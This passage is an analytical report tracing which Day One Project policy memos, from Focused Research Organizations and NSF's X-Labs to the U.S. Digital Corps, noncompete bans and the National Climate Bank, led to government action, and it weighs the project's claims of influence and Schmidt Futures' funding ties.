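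Rodriques and Marblestone asked the next administration to start 16 FROs, four a year for four years. Each would receive $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years. The total cost would be about $1 billion, an average of about $62.5 million each, towards the top of that range. For comparison, they put the cost of the Allen Institute's mouse brain atlas, a philanthropic project, at about $55 million.

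They wanted Congress to fund the programme as a whole and OSTP to oversee its development. Without such a programme, they wrote, Congress had to approve each new centre of this kind separately. It had recently created five similar centres for quantum technology, each with $25 million a year.

Their selection rules had two main requirements. A FRO had to be transformative, which usually meant building something that would make later research much cheaper, faster or more reliable. It also had to be focused, with a concrete goal, quantitative measures of progress and a fixed end. Core staff would work full-time, and renewal would be rare. Rodriques and Marblestone suggested that a programme manager, rather than a committee of peer reviewers, choose the projects, because a committee might reject an idea on which experts disagreed.

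Philanthropists acted on the proposal before the government did. In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that finds, launches and supports FROs. Convergent Research's *About us* reports almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions. Most of the listed funders are private, including the Wellcome Trust, the hedge-fund founder Ken Griffin, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture had also backed the Day One Project. The list also includes two federal agencies, the Energy Department's ARPA-E and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

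By April 2026 Convergent had launched twelve FROs, ten in the United States and two in Britain. Convergent worked on the British ones, Meridial and Echo Labs, with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026). ARIA lists a £15.4 million grant to Convergent over three years from March 2026. The memo's timetable would have produced 16 FROs in four years with federal money. Convergent is not far behind that, with twelve in about five years on mostly private money.

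Marblestone described their results to Correa in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview from December 2025. They included:

- the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets in the body
- a global atlas of how well adding alkaline material to seawater might work as a way of removing carbon dioxide from the air
- new methods for mapping brain circuits
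- software for checking mathematical proofs, which companies now use in AI for mathematics

Marblestone also reported a 27-fold improvement in the "cost-performance" of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Correa later described this as a 27-fold reduction in cost. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, an essay Marblestone and Gamick wrote with two colleagues, describes methods that increased the number of samples a laboratory could analyse in parallel by nearly 30 times. This should reduce the cost per sample, but probably not by the same factor, since staff and sample preparation also cost money.

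These are useful products, and several closely fit the memo's description of a FRO's purpose. They don't yet show that FROs do better than other uses of the same money. Marblestone and Gamick define success as a "scaled revolution" across a field, comparable to what cheap DNA sequencing did for biology, and it is too early for most of the twelve to have had that effect. A few have become nonprofits, and in late 2025 Marblestone expected the first major commercial spinouts soon. Rodriques called the model "still an experiment".

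Convergent has also changed some of the memo's rules with experience. It looks for projects that need 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years, so they can be smaller and shorter than those in the memo. Its early FROs set numerical milestones years in advance, as DARPA contracts do, but research was too unpredictable for that. Teams now keep one long-term goal and revise their short-term targets several times a year. Convergent has outside scientists review every project, despite the memo's doubts about peer review. Marblestone says their advice was valuable, provided they understood how ambitious the projects were meant to be.

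Recruitment was easier than Marblestone and Gamick had feared, though FROs struggle to match technology companies' pay for some senior jobs. Managing the teams was harder. Scientists rarely learn to run a large project in graduate school, so Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience.

### The National Science Foundation's version

On 12 December 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a programme to fund independent research teams outside universities and existing companies. NSF (2025) promised them full-time staff, freedom over their operations and money tied to milestones. This was close to what Rodriques and Marblestone had asked for. They had suggested that their programme could be run by a technology directorate that Congress was then considering for NSF. Congress later created that directorate, and it runs Tech Labs.

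In early reports, FAS described the whole programme as worth "up to $1 billion", while Zhang (2025), in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, reported $10 million to $50 million a year for each award, which would last at least four years. NSF planned to choose about three topics, fund two to four teams on each for a nine-month trial, and then keep one or two per topic, leaving three to six teams. Over four years, those teams would cost between $120 million and $1.2 billion, and $1 billion would pay for five at the maximum rate. NSF's announcement gave no total.

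NSF announced in May 2026 that it was renaming the programme X-Labs and committing $1.5 billion to it over ten years. That averages $150 million a year, enough to support three teams at a time at the maximum rate or 15 at the minimum.

The new name matched a proposal from Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank where Correa is a board member. In August 2025 Watney had proposed 25 federally funded "X-Labs", each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. NSF's award range is the same, and well above the memo's $5 million to $15 million a year. Watney's plan included FRO-style projects as one of several types of laboratory, so it seems to be the programme's closest model, with the memo as an earlier influence. NSF credits think tanks and "metascience experts", people who study how science works, but names neither proposal.

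X-Labs also differ from FROs in what they are meant to produce. Rodriques and Marblestone designed FROs to produce public goods that industry could not quickly turn into profit. NSF wants X-Labs to go beyond publications and datasets and develop "commercially viable platforms" that private investors will fund. The two aims can overlap, since a company can sell an instrument that researchers everywhere need. But a free dataset that saves thousands of laboratories money might never attract an investor, and Rodriques and Marblestone wrote in their memo that existing funders neglected such projects. Asked where NSF's money would be most useful, Rodriques recommended research that was "deeply pre-commercial" or open source.

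Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent laboratories. Other critics fear that X-Labs will take money from university research or escape public scrutiny. Correa defended the programme in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026), writing that it uses about 2% of NSF's research budget and that the money comes from the technology directorate's own funds, not from other directorates' grants. That answers the charge that NSF took money from existing grants, but the directorate could still have spent it on other things, including university projects.

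NSF had hoped to choose teams in the first half of 2026, but it invited the first proposals only in May, on scientific instruments and on quantum systems. In September it added three topics: AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". The first phase is due to start in December 2026, with up to $1.5 million for each team to organize and plan its project, according to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. As of 3 December, NSF had listed no selected teams on the programme's page and had scheduled an introductory webinar on the newest topic for 13 January 2027.

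## What happened to the other proposals, and how much credit the memos can claim

The federal government acted on six of ten other notable Day One proposals, but only two of the results, both fellowships, have lasted in roughly the form their authors wanted. Courts struck down two more, and Congress and the second Trump administration cancelled or redirected the other two. The six are notable because something like them happened later, so the ten can't be used to estimate a success rate for the whole series.

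| Proposal | What the government did | Evidence that the memo mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Corps | Launched it in August 2021 | Strong: a co-author announced it and now directs it | 71 fellows graduated in July 2026 |
| Entrepreneurial fellowship | Authorized $25 million a year in 2022 | Fairly strong: the lead author's nonprofit runs it | Much smaller than proposed |
| Ban on noncompete agreements | Issued a ban in April 2024 | Weak: Biden had campaigned on it | Struck down before it took effect |
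| FCC authority over broadband | Restored it in April 2024 | Weak: an old Democratic policy | Struck down in January 2025 |
| National Climate Bank | Created a $27 billion fund in 2022 | Weak: the House had already passed a bill | Grants cancelled and programme repealed in 2025 |
| Energy Department loan office | Revived it in 2021 and expanded it in 2022 | Weak: the office already existed | Redirected in 2025 |
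| ARPA-L | No equivalent | None | Not created |
| FAIRR Bureau | No equivalent | None | Not created |
| $50 billion-a-year technology office | No equivalent | None | Not created |
| COVID-19 misinformation commission | No equivalent | None | Not created |

### The two fellowships

The evidence that a program started with a Day One memo is strongest for the Digital Corps. Nick Sinai and Chris Kuang wrote the memo for the Federation of American Scientists in December 2020. They suggested two possible locations for the corps, one of which was the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that provides shared services to the rest of the government. In August 2021 GSA announced the U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship that would start with 30 fellows, within the range the memo had suggested.

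ITPro's *White House launches tech fellowship program to tackle key issues* reported at the time that the idea "initially came from the Day One Project". Kuang wrote the government's launch post, *Introducing the U.S. Digital Corps* (2021), in which he recalled searching the federal jobs site as a student and finding only an unpaid position installing basic software. He doesn't mention the memo, but it shares an author, a name, a term and a host agency with the government's program, which is probably not a coincidence.

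Martorana (2022) reported in *Preparing to Welcome the 2022 U.S. Digital Corps* that more than 1,000 people applied in the first week. The first fellows started in June 2022, several months later than the memo had proposed. The programme continued after the change of president. Kuang (2026), its director, reported in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 71 fellows had just graduated after working at 21 agencies, and that 87% were staying in full-time government jobs. Two of them had built a public dashboard on organ transplants, which Kuang credits with reducing the number of organs given to patients out of turn.

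In their memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Sinai and Kuang had hoped for much more, "potentially recruiting thousands per year". The Trump administration's separate Tech Force comes closer to that scale. It aims to hire 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year stints, with help from private companies, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). Neither programme comes close to replacing the nearly 20,000 technology employees who left their government roles in 2025.

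The entrepreneurial fellowship is also closely linked to its memo, though the government funded a much smaller version. Ilan Gur, Cheryl Martin and Fernando Gómez-Baquero wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in November 2020 that neither of two existing programmes adequately supported scientists who wanted to turn a discovery into a product, because one offered courses of at most eight weeks and the other gave grants only to existing companies. They proposed two years of full-time support for 400 new fellows a year, at about $500,000 each, or $200 million a year. They wanted agencies to count the cost towards their required spending on small-business research, so that no new appropriation would be needed.

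Congress authorized $25 million a year for the fellowship in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, a package of semiconductor subsidies and research programmes. At the memo's cost per fellow, that would pay for 50 people a year rather than 400. NSF launched the programme with at least $350,000 in direct support for each fellow, according to WILDLABS, an online community for conservation technology.

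NSF chose the nonprofit Activate to run the fellowship. Chartable's *Activate’s Ilan Gur*, a podcast listing, names Gur as Activate's founder and chief executive. The memo had recommended that an outside organization manage the fellowship, and much of its evidence came from Activate's fellows. Activate therefore had a reason to press for the programme and the contacts to do so, even without the Day One Project. By the time of the memo, the model was six years old and the Energy Department was already paying for versions of it at three national laboratories.

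Activate's results are impressive but hard to interpret. New America's *Unlocking America’s Deep Tech Potential* counts nearly 200 companies that have raised $3.6 billion since 2015. But by 2020 Activate had picked its 84 fellows from over a thousand applicants, and people that carefully selected might have raised a good deal of money without the fellowship. The fellowships seem to have continued into Trump's second term. FindGrants, a site that copies federal award records, lists an NSF award for two-year entrepreneurial fellowships, and the award number suggests a 2025 application.

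### Four policies that came and went

Mark Lemley and Orly Lobel's memo proposed a federal ban on noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining or starting a rival company after they leave a job. The Federation of American Scientists published it on 22 January 2021, two days after the inauguration. Biden had already promised during the campaign to eliminate most of these agreements. In July 2021 he signed an executive order urging the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to limit them, and in April 2024 the FTC banned nearly all of them.

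A federal judge in Texas struck down the ban that August, about two weeks before it would have taken effect, and ruled that the FTC had no power to issue it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. Correa had described the memo as "now partially implemented" in a March 2024 essay for the Federation of American Scientists, which was generous even then because the FTC had only proposed its rule.

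The broadband memo's proposal ended similarly. The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in April 2024, as the memo had recommended. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that broadband was legally an information service, which the FCC could not regulate in that way. The Supreme Court had decided six months earlier that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which removed the FCC's main defence.

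The summary on the Federation of American Scientists site also recommended that the FCC work with Congress to write the authority into law, to protect it from "potential future reversals", but Congress never did so. The memo can claim little credit for the reclassification, because it recommended a policy the new leadership already supported. The FCC had made the same change under Obama in 2015, and Democrats had wanted it back since the FCC repealed it in Trump's first term.

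The National Climate Bank had an even longer history. In *An Initiative to Build the National Climate Bank*, published in September 2020, Jeffrey Schub stated that the House of Representatives had passed legislation for it that July. Schub ran the Coalition for Green Capital, the main group lobbying for green banks, so the memo was part of a campaign that was already well under way.

Congress created a $27 billion Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund in 2022. Schub had proposed a single national bank, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided the money among several programmes and many recipients. It awarded $5 billion to Schub's coalition. In March 2025 the EPA cancelled $20 billion of the grants, and in July Congress repealed the programme. The recipients sued. An appeals panel sided with the EPA that September, though the full court later agreed to rehear the case.

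The Energy Department's loan office already existed, and the memo about it appeared after Biden took office. He appointed a new director in March 2021, and Congress greatly expanded the office's lending in 2022. In 2025 Congress replaced the office's newest lending programme, which had required many projects to reduce emissions, with Energy Dominance Financing, which has no such requirement. The office survived the Biden administration but lost much of the purpose for which the memo proposed reviving it.

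### The proposals that went nowhere

Congress didn't create ARPA-L, the proposed research agency for the Department of Labor, even though the proposal had better connections than almost any other from Day One. According to the biographies in the Federation of American Scientists memo, Jeff Kaplan spent most of 2020 on the Biden campaign's Innovation Policy Committee. He led its working group on skills and apprenticeships, whose subjects included how to pay for research on skill development. His co-author Arati Prabhakar became Biden's science adviser and director of OSTP in October 2022.

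A possible reason appears in the memo, which described federal and state research budgets in this area as "effectively zero". The memo presented this as an argument for acting, but the lack of funding also meant that no existing programme, laboratory or group of grant recipients would lobby for the money. The memo insisted on a separate budget line from Congress, predicting that ARPA-L would lose any competition with established parts of the Labor Department. ARPA-H, by contrast, had the support of patient groups and a president who had made it a personal cause.

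Congress didn't create the $50 billion-a-year technology office in the Commerce Department. The Day One Project later promoted a smaller proposal, a nonprofit "Foundational Tech Fund" with $5 billion a year for ten years, according to *Working the Refs*, a December 2022 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. The fund would have cost a fifth as much in total as the office, but Congress didn't fund it either.

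Congress has not set up the FAIRR Bureau, the independent AI regulator. Biden never appointed the COVID-19 misinformation commission, although he could have done so without legislation. In 2022, senators from both parties proposed a broader national commission on the pandemic, but Congress left it out of the final law. A House subcommittee investigated the pandemic response, but its inquiry was partisan and quite unlike the commission the memo had proposed.

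### The $2.6 billion claim

The Day One Project says that since 2020 it has "inspired" more than $2.6 billion in federal investment, eight federal initiatives and four executive actions, but it gives no breakdown alongside the claim. Almost all the money must be for ARPA-H, whose appropriations Correa put at over $2.5 billion in his March 2024 essay. That would be about 96% of the total and leave roughly $100 million for everything else. Four years of the entrepreneurial fellowship at $25 million a year would account for the remainder, but that is a guess, and it would count money that Congress had authorized but not necessarily provided.

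The dollar figure therefore depends on a proposal that Biden was already promoting before its Day One memo appeared. It is also out of date, because Congress has continued to fund ARPA-H. The same method would now give a much larger number, even if the project had no further influence. Such a total mainly measures how much the adopted ideas cost. The Digital Corps would hardly affect it, although the memo's influence is clearest there.

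The claim covers more than the transition memos. By March 2024 the project had run 18 accelerators, which produced 132 more memos and recommendations.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Annual Report 2022* comes closest to listing the successes. It states that "more than a dozen" Day One memos became law through the CHIPS and Science Act, then names seven measures, which it links to the memos in different terms. It describes the entrepreneurial fellowship as "based on" its memo, and says new requirements for training young researchers came about "thanks to" a memo and its author's advocacy. A programme of regional research centres "draws inspiration" from FROs. The other four measures are said to reflect, echo or align with a memo, or to respond to "calls made by many". This wording describes agreement between a memo and a law without establishing that one led to the other.

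Only the fellowship and the FROs are clearly proposals from the transition. Another measure, on places to test AI systems, is based on a memo from an accelerator that FAS held later. The eight initiatives could include several of the seven measures along with ARPA-H and the Digital Corps, but matching them would be speculative. The four executive actions are even harder to identify, though Biden's July 2021 order on competition is plausibly one of them. It addressed both noncompetes and net neutrality and set up a White House Competition Council, which resembles the task force on digital markets that another memo had proposed. But the order contained 72 initiatives, and about 125 memos were bound to overlap with some of them.

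### Campaign staff and Schmidt's money

People can bring an idea into government even if no one there reads the memo. Several people at the Day One Project had worked for the Biden campaign. According to the Federation of American Scientists' June 2021 staff list, Hannah Safford, a technical editor, had served on several of the campaign's policy committees. Daniel Goetzel, the entrepreneur in residence, had been on its finance committee and an economic policy group. Lander, who had signed the project's pre-election appeal, became Biden's science adviser.

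These connections make it hard to tell which way the ideas moved. A campaign adviser might take a memo's proposal to the candidate's team, or write a memo for the project about something the team had already discussed. Kaplan's work on skills research could be an example of either. But ARPA-L shows that good connections weren't enough, even when one of the authors later ran the White House science office.

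In March 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, one of the Day One Project's funders, had indirectly paid the salaries of people working at OSTP. One was Marc Aidinoff, by then the office's chief of staff, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), a commentary for the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Eric Schmidt had large investments in AI companies, and OSTP helped shape AI policy. The office's former general counsel, Rachel Wallace, later filed a whistleblower complaint about possible conflicts of interest.

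Schmidt Futures' money went through FAS. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1971 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which may keep paying them. For-profit companies can't take part, and Schmidt Futures was legally a limited liability company. It gave money to the Talent Hub, which the Day One Project had started in 2021 to place experts in government, and FAS sponsored the fellows. Senator Chuck Grassley later asked OSTP for its communications with FAS and for details of the staff whose salaries FAS had funded.

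Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) denied any undue influence. It described Schmidt Futures as one of 20 contributors to the fund, with no control over appointments, policies or the choice of agencies. It added that OSTP had funded staff with pooled philanthropic money for more than 25 years. The Federation of American Scientists likewise says that agency leaders define the jobs and select the fellows. It reported 43 placements across 11 agencies in 2022.

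The Tech Transparency Project was not persuaded and argued that Schmidt Futures had understated its role. It counted at least 24 fellows in government and quoted an article as saying that Schmidt Futures had "led" the creation of the Day One Project. It also found that some of the project's proposals matched Schmidt's interests, including the technology fund and a Commerce Department unit for the bioeconomy. The criticism about Schmidt Futures' role is partly misdirected, because Schmidt Futures had called itself one of 20 contributors to the Talent Hub's fund, and the watchdog's quotation replaces "the fund" with the name of the whole Day One Project.

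Schmidt Futures' funding created a potential conflict of interest even if it never chose a fellow, because an office might hesitate to upset a donor who helps pay its staff. This matters less in explaining what happened to the memos, since most of them came out before the Talent Hub existed, and the Tech Transparency Project doesn't identify a fellow who got one adopted. The technology fund, the group's clearest example of a proposal that would have suited Schmidt, never received its money from Congress.

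### The case for persistent authors

FAS credits follow-up work as well as the memos themselves. "Most of the ideas people write down in Washington fail to inspire action," Correa wrote in the 2022 annual report. In his 2024 essay he called the project's "policy entrepreneurs" its "secret sauce", meaning authors and staff who keep talking to officials and pushing for small advances after a memo comes out. FAS funded this kind of work in 2022, when it gave four early-career researchers fellowships to work on getting their own memos adopted.

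The successful transition memos fit this account well. Kuang went to work on the Digital Corps, Gur already had an organization that could run the fellowship, and Ling took the HARPA memo to Congress. Schub's coalition kept campaigning until it won billions of dollars, which it later lost.

Gur, Ling and Schub were pursuing their ideas before the Day One Project published them, and they would probably have continued without it. The project can claim more credit where it gave an author a first hearing or turned a loose idea into a plan that an agency could use. The Digital Corps comes closest to this among these proposals, because the memo gave GSA a design it could follow almost point by point, and GSA launched the programme within nine months.
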